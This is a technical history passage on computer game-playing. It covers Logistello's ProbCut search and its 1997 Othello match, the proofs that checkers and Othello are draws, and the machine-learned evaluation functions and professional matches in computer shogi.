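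A program that always plays the same way can lose the same game repeatedly. Buro designed his opening book to prevent this. The program stored its games as a tree, with the result at the end of each line. At each position, it scored the untried moves and added the best of them to the tree. Minimax then carried these values back to the starting position.

Suppose Logistello loses a game by 6 discs, and the best untried move in some earlier position has a score of −2. If that position comes up again, the program will choose the untried move. It can also use an opponent's successful moves when it plays the other color.

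At one point the opening book held about 23,000 games, and several computers extended it all day through self-play. In *Frequently asked questions about the match*, Buro called himself a lousy Othello player and said he did not dare interfere with the program's choice of openings. Murakami found that people had great trouble reaching even an equal position against them.

### ProbCut

Alpha-beta search skips only moves that cannot change the choice. Buro also wanted to skip those that were very unlikely to change it. His method, ProbCut, which he published in 1995, starts from the fact that a shallow search usually gives nearly the same score as a deep one. It describes the relationship as

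v_d = a × v_s + b + e,

where v_s is the shallow score, v_d the deep score, and e a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Buro estimated a, b and σ by running both searches on a large number of positions. In the first version, the shallow search went 4 ply deep and the deep one 8.

During a game, the program runs the shallow search first and uses it to predict the deep search's score. If the prediction is at least t × σ above beta or below alpha, the program skips the deep search. Buro found by experiment that t = 1.5 worked best.

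Suppose σ is 4 discs, alpha is 2 and beta is 6. The required margin is 1.5 × 4 = 6 discs, so the program skips the deep search if the prediction is at least 6 + 6 = 12 or at most 2 − 6 = −4.

| 4-ply score | Predicted 8-ply score | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 13.8 | skips the deep search and treats the score as at least 6 |
| 8 | 8.3 | runs the deep search |
| −5 | −6.0 | skips the deep search and treats the score as at most 2 |

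In the first row, the cut is a mistake only if the deep search would have returned less than 6, which is 7.8 discs, or 1.95 standard deviations, below the prediction. The probability of this is about 2.6%. If the prediction were exactly 12, the probability would be about 6.7%. The shallow search takes very little computation. With ten moves per position and perfect move ordering, it has 199 final positions, compared with 19,999 for the deep search.

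The version with ProbCut won 74% of a 70-game tournament against the version without it. Buro later extended the method to many pairs of depths, up to 5 and 17 ply, and called it Multi-ProbCut. It searched selected lines 5 to 7 ply deeper than a full search and beat the full search about 80% of the time. Buro reports in *Multi-ProbCut Search* (2002) that the two were equally strong when Multi-ProbCut had 4% of the thinking time.

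ProbCut depends on a good evaluation function, because errors in the scores make σ larger and cuts rarer or riskier. Gunnar Andersson, who wrote the Othello program Zebra, measured standard deviations below 5 discs for all the pairs of depths he tried. But in *Re: whats probcut?* (Andersson, 1999), he also reported that many other Othello programmers had found that ProbCut made their programs weaker. All the successful versions he knew of used evaluation functions with weights set by regression. ProbCut suits chess less well, partly because pending captures make evaluations less accurate. In *First Experimental Results of ProbCut Applied to Chess*, Jiang and Buro found no significant gain from the basic version, though Multi-ProbCut seemed to help.

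### The matches against Nakajima and Murakami

Murakami's match came about because of a 1993 article in *Byte*, in which the computer scientist Hans Berliner wrote that Othello players were refusing all computer challenges because they sensed they might lose. Murakami was angry and wrote to Berliner that he would play anyone, human or not. Berliner could not find sponsors. In 1995 Buro asked Murakami if he was still interested, and they agreed to play. Murakami won the world championship in 1996.

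Shortly before the match, Logistello played two games over the internet against Tetsuya Nakajima, who had just won the Meijin title, one of Japan's most important. Each player had 30 minutes a game. Logistello won 39–25 and 35–29 on July 31, 1997, according to *Tetsuya Nakajima vs. Logistello* (1997). In the second game, the result predicted by the program's endgame search changed several times before it settled on a narrow win.

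Murakami played Logistello at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, New Jersey, from August 4 to 7. Under the *Match Rules*, each side had two hours per game, and the players switched colors after every game. Buro or another operator placed and flipped the discs for Logistello, and the program's clock kept running during most technical faults. If the operator made a mistake and pressed the clock before correcting it, Murakami got five extra minutes. Murakami had been able to study hundreds of the program's earlier games.

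The program ran on an ordinary PC. *About the players* gives the processor as a 233 MHz Pentium Pro, though Buro's later survey has 200 MHz. At the lower speed, it searched about 160,000 positions a second. Althoefer (1997), in *Othello man machine match*, posted the scores:

| Game | Murakami | Logistello |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 48 |
| 2 | 16 | 48 |
| 3 | 26 | 38 |
| 4 | 9 | 55 |
| 5 | 26 | 38 |
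| 6 | 27 | 37 |

Murakami wrote that he had never lost to a human as completely as he did in game 4. In game 5, after he played h3 on move 35, Logistello searched for about three minutes and found a forced win with 25 squares still empty. Murakami knew only that he seemed to be a little behind. Buro concluded that the program could beat any human player, even on ordinary hardware.

### How long had programs been ahead?

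Six wins in a row are strong evidence that Logistello was the better player. If the two had been equal, it would have had only a 1.6% chance of winning all six games. The match is less useful for measuring how much better Logistello was, because even if Murakami had been good enough to win one game in three, he would still have had about a 9% chance of losing 6–0.

Others thought the gap was much larger. In the discussion after Althoefer's post, Jay Scott, who ran a website on machine learning in games, wrote that it would have been surprising if Murakami had won even one game. He compared the top programs' lead to Kasparov's lead over a chess player rated 2000. That was about 800 points, enough for Kasparov to expect around 99% of the score. Scott gave no measurements to support this, but Murakami's view was similar. He had hoped to win one game, and afterward he wrote that he would have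 lost even if he had been ten times stronger. Althoefer agreed with Scott but pointed out that several strong players had claimed right up to the match that humans were better under fair conditions and with money at stake.

Another program, Hannibal, also played at this level. *Tournament Results* shows it finishing ahead of Logistello in several events in 1996 and 1997. In the 25 tournaments the record covers, from 1993 to 1997, the only human to reach the top three without a program's help was Colin Springer, who tied for second in 1994. The record doesn't show how many strong humans entered, so this is weak evidence of how humans compared with programs.

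The date when programs took the lead is less certain. Logistello's results in 1997 are weak evidence of its strength in 1993, when it searched about 16,000 positions a second and had neither ProbCut nor the later evaluation function. Cerf may have been right in 1981 that programs had caught up, and BILL's win over Rose is consistent with that, but one champion's opinion and a few isolated games cannot establish it. The first solid evidence of superhuman play is from 1997, but programs probably reached that level some years earlier, when the best programs rarely played the best humans.

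## Proving the result of checkers and Othello

Logistello's six wins over Murakami showed that it was the stronger player, but no number of wins can prove that a program is unbeatable. That requires solving the game, which means working out the result when neither side makes a mistake. Schaeffer's group solved checkers in 2007, and Hiroki Takizawa of the Japanese company Preferred Networks solved Othello in 2023, both finding that the game is a draw.

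### Levels of solution

Researchers use three levels of solution, which Victor Allis defined in 1994. A game is ultra-weakly solved if they know the result of perfect play but not necessarily how to achieve it. The usual example is Hex, in which two players place stones and try to connect opposite sides of the board. Hex can't end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could then place a stone anywhere and follow that strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the first player must have a winning strategy, though nobody knows what it is on large boards.

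A game is weakly solved if researchers know its result under perfect play and have a strategy that secures that result from the start, which a computer can carry out with reasonable resources. Without the limit on resources, chess would already count as solved, because minimax could find the result given unlimited time. A game is strongly solved if researchers can give the result and the best move for every position that legal play can reach.

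Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four, shows how much more a strong solution covers than a weak one. Of the first player's seven opening moves, one wins, two draw and four lose, according to *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025). A weak solution needs the winning move and answers to whatever the opponent does next. A strong solution must also cover everything that can follow the other six openings.

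These levels don't apply to games with hidden cards. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) explains that in these games researchers look for strategies close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

A weak solution of a drawn game guarantees only a draw. If the opponent blunders, the strategy may miss the win, because it only has to avoid losing. A program that played this way could draw every game against a novice, so it need not be superhuman in the sense of beating people reliably. Its results would then look far worse than those of Chinook, which was already better than any human when it could still lose occasionally.

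### Working on checkers from both ends

Schaeffer's group worked on checkers from both the end and the beginning of the game. By 1996 they had used retrograde analysis to find the exact result of every position with up to eight pieces, but they stopped because the rest of the problem was still too hard. They started again in 2001, when computers were much faster, and rebuilt in a month the eight-piece databases that had first taken seven years. Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* describes dozens of computers working night and day for 18 years, but omits this five-year break.

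In 2005 the group finished the databases for all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces and compressed them into 237 gigabytes. Only about one checkers position in 13 million has so few pieces, but forced captures bring games to these positions quickly. A single lookup can then replace a very long search. In the ending with five kings against three kings and two checkers, the longest win takes 279 ply.

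A program called the proof-tree manager worked forward from the start of the game. It kept the upper part of the game tree on disk and picked out positions whose results the proof still required, several hundred at a time. In the last year of the project, an average of about 50 computers worked on these positions. The team also gave the manager a line of best play from the checkers literature, because without one it wasted a lot of time looking for the important moves.

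Chinook searched each position first, usually for about 15 seconds and to a depth of 17 to 23 ply. If that did not settle the result, a second program spent up to 100 seconds on the position using proof-number search.

### Proof-number search

Alpha-beta search examines one branch after another to a chosen depth. Proof-number search tests a yes-or-no statement, such as "Black can win from here", and at each step explores the branch that looks easiest to settle.

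To find that part, the program gives each position a proof number, the smallest number of untested positions that would have to turn out well for Black to prove the statement. An untested position counts as 1. When it is Black's turn, one winning move is enough, so the program takes the smallest proof number among the moves. When it is White's turn, Black needs an answer to every reply, so the program adds the proof numbers together. A disproof number is the smallest number of untested positions that would have to turn out well for White to refute the statement.

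Suppose Black can play A or B. White has three replies to A but only one to B, because B forces a capture. The program has tested none of the resulting positions.

| Black's move | White's replies | Proof number | Disproof number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either (the whole position) | – | smaller of 3 and 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The program tries B first. If the position after White's reply is a win for Black, the proof number falls to 0 and the statement is true. If not, B's proof number becomes infinite and the program tries A. The search therefore favors forced captures, because they leave the opponent few replies.

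The team used a variant of this method that needs less memory. For each position, the solver could test whether the player to move was winning and whether that player was losing. It usually tested the less likely possibility first. If Chinook's score suggested a big advantage for that player, the solver first tried to show that the position was not a loss. This was easier than proving a win, and it was often the only result about the position that the manager needed to prove the whole game a draw.

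Checkers positions can also repeat, and repetition counts as a draw, so a stored result may be correct only for the moves that led to that position. The team had to design both the manager and the solvers to avoid reusing such a result where it did not apply.

### The rising threshold

Most of the work in an ordinary proof goes into positions that any good player would consider decided. Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues put these off for as long as they could. Their 2005 paper, *Solving Checkers*, explains how they did this for the White Doctor, a difficult tournament opening and the first they solved.

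Chinook's scores counted a checker as 100 points. The manager began with a threshold of 125, treating positions that scored above this as likely wins and those below −125 as likely losses, and built a complete proof on those assumptions. It then raised the threshold by 5 points, reopened the positions that no longer qualified, and completed the proof again. It repeated this until the threshold was higher than any possible score, so that no assumptions were left.

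The team started on the White Doctor in November 2003 and had the outline for a threshold of 125 a month later. Replacing the assumptions with proofs took until January 2005. The losing side can make terrible moves, such as giving away a checker for nothing, to delay reaching a database position, and the program had to follow all of them to the end. In August 2004 the team thought it had finished, but then found that an old error had left out some trivial positions in which one side was ahead by seven or more checkers.

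The solvers read so much data from disk that they rarely used more than 10% of the processor's capacity, so faster processors alone would not have helped much. They could run only on computers with 300 gigabytes of free local disk space.

### Why 19 openings were enough

After solving the White Doctor opening, the team expected to need roughly 50 more three-move openings, but in the end 19 were enough. Black moves first and has seven possible opening moves. To prove that checkers is a draw, the team had to show that at least one of these moves avoids a loss for Black and that none of them wins.

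| Black's first move | What the team showed | Openings solved |
|---|---|---|
| 9–13 | Black can draw against each of White's seven replies | 7 |
| 9–14, 10–14, 10–15, 11–15 and 11–16 | one White reply to each move prevents a Black win | 5 |
| 12–16 | White's reply 24–19 prevents a Black win, whichever of seven moves comes next | 7 |

In the middle row, White's reply forces Black to capture, so the team had only one continuation to check for each move. White could also have forced a capture after 12–16, but human analysts believed this line won for Black. The team instead chose a reply that didn't force a capture, so it had to examine all seven of Black's next moves.

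The proof covers only a small share of the openings that tournament players may have to play. Schaeffer and colleagues counted 174 distinct three-move openings and had hoped to solve them all.

The manager sent the solvers about 15 million positions in total, and each search looked at roughly 10 million more. That is around 10^14 positions, or one in every five million of the game's 5 × 10^20. Many positions in the game cannot arise if one side follows the drawing strategy. Even for those that can, the proof often needs only a limit, such as "Black gets at most a draw", instead of the exact result.

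Neither the databases nor the search would have worked alone. Databases for the whole game would have taken about 10^18 bytes, even with very good compression. Alpha-beta search without databases would have had to examine about 10^21 positions even with perfect move ordering.

The team checked its results in several ways. Ed Gilbert, who wrote the checkers program KingsRow, had independently confirmed all the nine-piece databases and 30% of the ten-piece ones by 2005. A different solver repeated many of the searches. Schaeffer and colleagues also compared their White Doctor proof with 428 positions in Richard Fortman's *Basic Checkers* and found no disagreement about any result. The agreement reflects well on the human analysts, who had worked on the opening for 75 years.

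### The Othello proof

Endgame databases don't suit Othello, so Takizawa used Edax, a strong Othello program, to solve the last part of each game by search. Takuto Yamana's Japanese explainer, *Let's Settle in Black and White Whether "Othello Is Solved"* (2024), describes the proof as dividing the game's 60 moves into groups of 10, 14 and 36.

Takizawa began by listing all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, counting symmetrical ones once and leaving out those without a legal move. Edax spent ten seconds on each to predict its score, and longer on those that looked close to a draw. Takizawa then selected 2,587 positions that would together prove the game a draw if their predicted scores were correct. Where the scores left him a choice, he preferred positions that had often come up in 61,549 recorded human games.

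He then had to test the predictions. From each chosen position, his program searched 14 moves ahead, to positions with 36 empty squares. Quick predictions were less reliable at this stage, but the program used them provisionally to decide which positions it needed to solve. Edax solved those exactly, and the program replaced the predictions with the results. It repeated this process until the proof no longer depended on any prediction. All 2,587 original predictions were correct.

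Edax solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares and searched roughly a billion positions for each, or about 1.5 × 10^18 in total. As in checkers, much of the effort went into positions where one side was clearly ahead. Edax's evaluation function seems to make larger errors in positions that never come up between good players, which made some searches very slow.

A proof like this cannot use methods such as ProbCut, which skips moves that are only probably worse. In the forum thread *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023), John Kominek asked whether Takizawa's changes to Edax had ruled out such shortcuts. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, replied that the program already switches ProbCut off when it solves a position to the end. He then inspected the changed code and approved it. Othello scores run from −64 to +64, but Takizawa often needed to know only whether a position was better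 or worse than a draw, so he could set narrow limits of −3 and +3. Such narrow limits can make the shallow early searches return poor moves, so the final search tries moves in a bad order. Takizawa therefore widened the limits for the early searches and kept them narrow for the final one, which affects the speed of the search but not the result. On 37 test positions, Delorme found a saving of less than 2%.

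Yamana writes that Othello players were already nearly certain that perfect play leads to a draw. He expects little change in how they play, because no human can memorize all the best moves.

### The gap between superhuman play and proof

The proof for checkers came 13 years after Chinook's title in 1994, and 11 years after 1996, the better date for superhuman play. The proof for Othello came 26 years after Logistello's match in 1997, and the gap is longer if programs had overtaken people before then.

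| | Checkers | Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Positions in the game | 5 × 10^20 | 10^28 |
| Typical number of legal moves | 3 | 10 |
| Positions searched for the proof | about 10^14 | about 1.5 × 10^18 |
| Exact results near the end | stored in databases | found by search |
| Superhuman play | 1996 | 1997 at the latest |
| Proof | 2007 | 2023 |

Othello has about 20 million times as many positions as checkers, but its proof took only about 15,000 times as much searching. The difference in difficulty is therefore smaller than the difference in the number of positions. The rules about captures probably matter more. In checkers, a forced capture often leaves only one legal move and brings the game closer to positions in the databases. An Othello player can usually choose between several moves, and the discs stay on the board.

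The amount of computation needed explains much of the delay. At Logistello's 1997 speed of about 160,000 positions a second, the Othello proof would have taken about 300,000 years. Takizawa measured Edax at about 12 million positions a second per gigahertz of processor core. At that rate, a single 3-gigahertz core would have needed more than 1,300 years, but 5,000 of them could do the work in about three months. Some of the improvement came from better software, and the rest from faster machines.

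When each game was solved also depended on who took an interest. Schaeffer's group set out to solve checkers in 1989, before its program was the best player. Takizawa worked on Othello largely under a company rule that let employees spend 20% of their time on their own ideas, and ran most of the calculations on a computer cluster. Somebody with a large enough budget could probably have solved Othello a few years earlier. In 2007 Schaeffer's group named it as the next popular game likely to be solved, and warned that it would need far more computing power than checkers.

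### Solutions that punish mistakes

Strongly solving Othello on the full board looks infeasible, but a program can play perfectly without having solved every position. *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) defined a level in between. A game is semi-strongly solved if a program knows the exact value of every position that can arise when at least one player always makes the best move, whatever the opponent does, and knows that player's best move each time. Such a program takes full advantage of every mistake its opponent makes, and it can ignore positions that arise only after both sides have made a mistake.

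To compute this kind of solution, Takizawa changed alpha-beta search so that it skips less. On the opponent's turns it examines every legal move, because the opponent might choose any of them. On the program's own turns it finds the exact value and the best move, and needs only ordinary alpha-beta search to show that the other moves are no better.

If each position has b moves and the depth is d ply, the search grows at most in proportion to d × b^(d/2), compared with b^(d/2) for a weak solution in the best case. The extra factor of d arises because the opponent can make a first mistake at any point in the game, and each possibility requires a new proof.

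Takizawa tested the method on a 6×6 Othello board. Joel Feinstein had weakly solved this version in 1993, when he announced in *Re: 6x6 Othello* (1993) that the second player wins 20–16. That took two weeks of computer time and about 40 billion positions, according to *Perfect play in 6x6 Othello from two alternative starting positions*. Takizawa counted the distinct positions needed for each level:

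| Level of solution for 6×6 Othello | Distinct positions |
|---|---|
| Weak | 1.3 billion |
| Semi-strong | 43 billion |
| Strong | more than 4.4 trillion by the time the board holds 25 discs |

The attempt at a strong solution stopped at 25 discs because the computer ran out of storage. The semi-strong solution took 32 times as many positions as the weak one, and a 6×6 game lasts at most 32 moves. The formula leaves out constant factors, so such a close match must be partly luck. The counts also omit the extra searches that chose which move to try first, so the real work was greater for both solutions. If the ratio also matched the maximum game length on the full board, a semi-strong solution of ordinary Othello would take about 60 times as much work as the 2023 proof.

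To play, a program needs only 97 million of the 43 billion positions. The rest are used to prove that its moves are right. In Connect Four, Takizawa found that a semi-strong solution was about 9,000 times smaller than a strong one.

Takizawa published the 6×6 solution as a 138.4-gigabyte package so that others could check it. Yen, Su and colleagues had reported a strong solution of 6×6 Othello in 2014, computed on spare machines at five universities, but Takizawa could find no data from it to download. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) notes that earlier results for small Go boards also cannot be reproduced from public material. It estimates the risk of error from defective processor cores in such calculations at about one in a thousand. This is much greater than the risk from the numerical signatures that programs usually use to identify positions. Two positions could in principle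 share a signature, but the chance is negligible when signatures are long.

Exact scores are also useful in games between people. In *Handicap Design for 6×6 Othello Using Complete Analysis* (2025), researchers in Japan used a complete analysis of the game to design handicaps for players of unequal strength. They calculated how many discs each handicap was worth with perfect play, then had players with different ratings try the handicaps. The larger the calculated advantage, the more often the player who received it won.

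## Machine-tuned evaluation in shogi

Shogi is far too large to solve with present methods, and its programs took much longer to catch the best players than checkers and Othello programs did. In 1997, when Logistello beat Murakami at Othello, the best shogi programs still played like strong amateurs. They improved quickly after about 2005, when programmers began to fit evaluation weights to professional games instead of setting them by hand.

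### Why chess methods worked less well

Early shogi programmers borrowed the design of chess programs, with alpha-beta search and a hand-written evaluation function. *Computer Shogi 2000 through 2004* puts the average number of legal moves at about 80, compared with 35 in chess. Near the end of a game, when both players have several captured pieces to drop, the number can pass 200. Even with perfect move ordering, a six-ply search reaches about a million final positions with 80 moves per turn, but about 86,000 with 35.

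Endgame databases don't help in shogi, because captured pieces return to the board. Evaluation is also harder than in chess. A chess player who loses a queen for nothing has almost certainly lost the game, so a chess program can rely heavily on counting pieces. A shogi endgame is usually a race to checkmate, and losing a rook may not matter if the player's own attack is faster. A program therefore has to give more weight to king safety, and less to material, as the game goes on. King safety depends on where the pieces around the king stand, and four of the eight kinds of piece move only one square at a time, so a badly placed defender can't easily get back.

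Programs were good at solving checkmate problems long before they were good at the rest of the game. In these problems, called tsume shogi, every attacking move must be a check, which reduces the moves to consider to about five per position. A solver by Ayumu Nagai, which used proof and disproof numbers, solved almost all the problems that take 300 ply or more. In ordinary games, though, a player facing defeat can drop one piece after another to give check, which pushes the loss beyond the depth of the search. The program IS Shogi dealt with this by storing any checkmate it found and testing whether it still worked after the checks ran out.

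### From the first program to strong amateur play

*The early history of computer Shogi* (Sei, 2014) dates the first shogi program, a solver for tsume (checkmate problems), to 1967. Takenobu Takizawa's group wrote the first program to play whole games in November 1974. They predicted that programs would need about 50 years to reach amateur 1-dan, the level of a good club player. Amateurs rise through the kyu grades to the dan grades. Professionals have a separate dan scale, which starts at 4-dan and represents a much higher standard.

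Programs of the 1980s were at kyu level. In 1995 Hiroyuki Iida, a professional player and researcher, rated the best ones as strong 1-dan amateurs, so the prediction was almost 30 years too cautious. Takizawa credits much of this progress to the Computer Shogi Association, which he and Yoshiyuki Kotani founded in 1986. Its annual tournament began in 1990 with six programs and had 55 by 2001.

In 2004 Kiyokazu Katsumata, a professional who had followed the tournament for ten years, estimated that the leading programs had reached about amateur 5-dan. He also played the winners himself at a handicap:

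| Year | Program | Pieces Katsumata played without | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | IS Shogi | rook and bishop | program |
| 2004 | YSS | rook | program |
| 2005 | Gekisashi | bishop | program |

The 2004 result surprised almost everyone. Student champions had won only about a third of their games against professional champions at the same handicap. But in October 2005 Toshiyuki Moriuchi, who held the Meijin title, one of the two most prestigious in shogi along with the Ryuo, beat YSS at 30 seconds a move while playing without a bishop.

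Gekisashi already used professional games to guide its search. Its developers counted how often professionals played each type of move. For example, professionals moved an attacked rook to safety 70% of the time. The program multiplied these probabilities along each line and stopped when the product fell below a threshold, so it looked further ahead along lines professionals were likely to play.

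### How Bonanza learned from professional games

Kunihito Hoki, a chemist at the University of Toronto, began writing Bonanza in his spare time in 2004. He released it in 2005, and it won the world computer championship in 2006. He described its training in *Optimal control of minimax search results to learn positional evaluation* (2006). The program fitted more than 10,000 weights to about 60,000 game records.

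Later versions had far more. Hoki and Kaneko (2014), in *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search*, list four groups:

| What the weight depends on | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| The kind of piece | 13 |
| The square of one king, and one other piece | 60,876 |
| The squares of both kings, and one other piece | 2,425,950 |
| The square of one king, and two other pieces | 44,222,454 |

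For example, one weight in the last group is the value of having two gold generals on particular squares when the king is on a particular square. Like Logistello, Bonanza scores a position by adding up table entries, at most about 2,800 of which apply to any one position.

Buro had fitted Logistello's weights to the results of positions, many of which his program could work out exactly. A shogi program can't search from the middle of a game to the end, and Hoki and Kaneko knew of no decent evaluation function for shogi or chess fitted to wins and losses. Hoki used professionals' moves instead. He assumed that each professional's move was better than every other legal move, and looked for weights that would lead the program's search to the same move.

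The main part of the function that the training makes as small as possible is

J = sum over positions p, and over the other legal moves m, of T(s(d) − s(m)),

where d is the professional's move, and s(d) and s(m) are the scores that the search gives to d and m. The function T turns each difference into a number between 0 and 1:

T(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(ax)), with a = 0.0273.

A pawn is worth about 120 points on this scale. Suppose there are three other legal moves in a position:

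| Other move | s(d) − s(m) | T |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 0.06 |
| Second | 0 | 0.50 |
| Third | −100 | 0.94 |

This position adds 1.50 to J. The third move adds almost 1 because the search scores it above the professional's move, and the first adds almost nothing. J is therefore a smoothed count of the moves that the program wrongly ranks above the professional's. A plain count would stay the same under most small changes to the weights, so it would not show which way to change them.

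The training repeats three steps:

1. Run a shallow search after every legal move in every training position, and find the later position that each score comes from.
2. Use those positions to work out whether raising each weight would increase or reduce J.
3. Move each weight by one small, fixed step in the direction that reduces J.

Hoki and Kaneko searched one ply ahead, plus any captures, and repeated steps 2 and 3 thirty-two times before searching again. They also added two terms to J. The first fixes the total of the 13 piece values. Without it, the weights could grow indefinitely, because doubling them all doesn't change the program's choice of moves. The second penalizes large weights for the other features, which stops the program from fitting chance patterns in the training games. This penalty left 96.3% of the weights at zero and about 1.7 million in use, not many more than Logistello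 had. Without the penalty, the program kept getting better at predicting the training games but, after 50 rounds, got worse at predicting new ones.

The full training used 47,566 games, and 200 rounds took about a week on one workstation. The resulting program chose the expert's move in 37% of positions from games outside the training set. It could play better than this figure suggests, because many positions have several good moves and the test allowed only a very shallow search. When the program searched one ply deeper than an otherwise identical opponent, it won about 80% of the time.

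### What it replaced

Earlier shogi programmers had chosen features and adjusted the weights by hand, as the Deep Blue team did in chess. Deep Blue had 8,150 weights (Igami 2017, *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation*), and nobody could have adjusted millions by hand. Hoki and Kaneko compared the two approaches by playing their program against a 2008 version of GPS Shogi, whose weights were mostly hand-tuned. Both programs examined the same number of positions per move. When Hoki and Kaneko's program used only the first two groups of weights in the table, training raised its score from 11% to 59%.

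GPS Shogi's programmers switched to a variant of Hoki's method in 2009, and the program won the championship that year. From 2009 to 2013, no program with a conventional hand-tuned evaluation finished in the top five.

Others had tried machine learning in shogi before Hoki. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) notes that Beal and Smith had used self-play to learn the values of the pieces from random starting values. Igami reports that Kaneko used some machine learning in GPS Shogi as early as 2003, and that Tsuruoka began to use a related method in Gekisashi in 2004. But shogi programmers generally credit Hoki as the first to build a whole evaluation function from data. He published his source code in 2009, which made the method easy to copy. Some of the improvement in these years came from faster computers rather than from Bonanza.

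### The matches against professionals

| Date | Human side | Program | Program's wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2007 | Akira Watanabe, Ryuo | Bonanza | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| October 2010 | Ichiyo Shimizu, women's Osho champion | Akara | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| January 2012 | Kunio Yonenaga, retired former Meijin | Bonkras | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| March–April 2013 | Five professionals | Five programs | 3 | 1 | 1 |
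| March–April 2014 | Five professionals | Five programs | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| March–April 2015 | Five professionals | Five programs | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| April–May 2016 | Takayuki Yamasaki | Ponanza | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| April–May 2017 | Amahiko Sato, Meijin | Ponanza | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Bonanza resigned against Watanabe after 112 moves. Watanabe thought he could have lost if the program had strengthened its defense before attacking, and Igami writes that Watanabe regretted agreeing to play. Bonanza was still well below the top. Two months later it finished fourth in the computer championship, and the winner, YSS, lost a 15-minute game to Yukio Kato, a leading amateur. In 2008 Tanase Shogi beat Kato, and Gekisashi beat the amateur Meijin, Toru Shimizugami. These were single fast games, but they suggest programs were about level with the best amateurs by then.

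Akara combined four programs, Gekisashi, GPS Shogi, Bonanza and YSS, on 169 computers. Each program voted for a move, and Akara played the one with the most votes, or Gekisashi's choice if there was a tie. Voting can remove a mistake that only one program makes, but not mistakes they share. Shimizu resigned after 86 moves. Watanabe said she had had plenty of chances to win, and the strongest players in the main professional ranks were well above her level.

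Yonenaga was 68 when he played Bonkras. On his first turn he made an odd king move to take the program out of its opening library. He lost, as he had in an online practice game in December 2011 when he tried the same move. Eiki Ito, who wrote Bonkras, had estimated in 2011 that programs like his were at the level of lower- to middle-ranking professionals.

The five-game team matches called Denosen tested this more thoroughly. In 2013 Ponanza beat Shinichi Sato, who became the first active player from the main professional ranks to lose such a game. GPS Shogi, running on 667 computers and searching 280 million positions a second, beat Hiroyuki Miura, who played in the top class of the professional league. In 2014 each program had to run on a single six-core processor, and those with recorded speeds searched only 3 or 4 million positions a second. The programs still won four of the five games,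 so their success did not depend on huge machines.

Professionals won the 2015 match 3–2, partly by finding faults in the programs. Takuya Nagase declined to promote his bishop, which is legal but rarely useful. His opponent, Selene, couldn't handle the move and forfeited, though Nagase already had the better position. Chikara Akutsu lured AWAKE into a known trap that would cost it a bishop, and its programmer resigned after 21 moves. These losses count, as Chinook's programming error did in checkers, because a program isn't reliably stronger than opponents who can find its weaknesses in advance.

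### Learning from the program's own play

A program that learns only from human games may copy human mistakes. Hoki and Kaneko tested how much the quality of the games matters by training versions of Bonanza on amateur games from an online server and playing them against the version trained on expert games. The version trained on games by the weakest amateurs won 33% of its games, and the one trained on games by the strongest won 42%. The true difference may be larger, because all the versions started from weights already trained on expert games.

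Issei Yamamoto named his program Ponanza in tribute to Bonanza. From 2014 he used self-play to look for better weights than those fitted to professional games. Ponanza's evaluation formula learned to predict the results of the program's own searches, as in Samuel's checkers program. Similar self-play had already worked in backgammon.

DeepMind's AlphaZero used no human games. It began with random play and trained a large neural network on 24 million games against itself. The network estimated who was winning and which moves were worth examining, so AlphaZero examined only about 40,000 positions a second, compared with 35 million for Elmo, the 2017 world computer champion. In the match against Elmo reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, AlphaZero won 90 games, lost 8 and drew 2. It had passed Elmo's level after about two hours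 of training on thousands of specialized processors.

### Small networks that update quickly

Alpha-beta search needs an evaluation function that runs millions of times a second, and AlphaZero's network was much too slow for that. In 2018 the shogi programmer Yu Nasu introduced a small network, NNUE, that is fast enough on an ordinary processor. The name stands for "efficiently updatable neural network", with the initials reversed.

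The input to Nasu's network is a list of pairs, each combining a king's square with the position of one other piece, much like the second group of Bonanza's weights. Each pair adds a single number to the score in Bonanza, whereas in NNUE it adds 256 numbers to a set of totals, with a separate set for each king. Further small layers then combine the totals into a score. These layers let the value of one piece depend on all the others, which a weighted sum can do only if the programmer supplies a feature for every combination.

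The network is fast because most moves change few of its inputs. Shogi always has 38 pieces besides the kings, counting those in hand, so computing one king's totals from scratch takes 38 × 256 = 9,728 additions. When a piece other than that king moves without capturing, the program subtracts the piece's old list and adds its new one, which takes 512 operations. The program recomputes the totals from scratch only when that king moves.

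YaneuraOu, one of the first programs to use NNUE, won the world computer championship in 2019. Stockfish, the leading open-source chess program, adopted the method from shogi in 2020, after decades in which shogi programmers had borrowed from chess.

### When did programs pass the best humans?

In early 2014 Hoki and Kaneko wrote that no shogi evaluation function could yet outplay grandmasters, although chess had several that could. By October 2015 the best programs were as strong as the best humans, according to *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)* (2015). That month the Information Processing Society of Japan ended its Akara project because programs would probably win a series against top professionals. Takizawa (2019), in *Contemporary Computer Shogi (May 2019)*, judged that programs had passed the top professional level. Yoshiharu Habu, the leading player of the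 period, had predicted in 1996 that a computer would beat him in 2015, but he never played one in these matches.

The match results alone leave some doubt. If Ponanza and Sato had been equally strong, Ponanza would still have had a 25% chance of winning both games. Its record in the matches against professionals from 2013 to 2017 was seven wins and no losses, which would happen less than 1% of the time between equally strong players. However, Yamamoto kept improving the program during those years, and most of its opponents were not among the best players.

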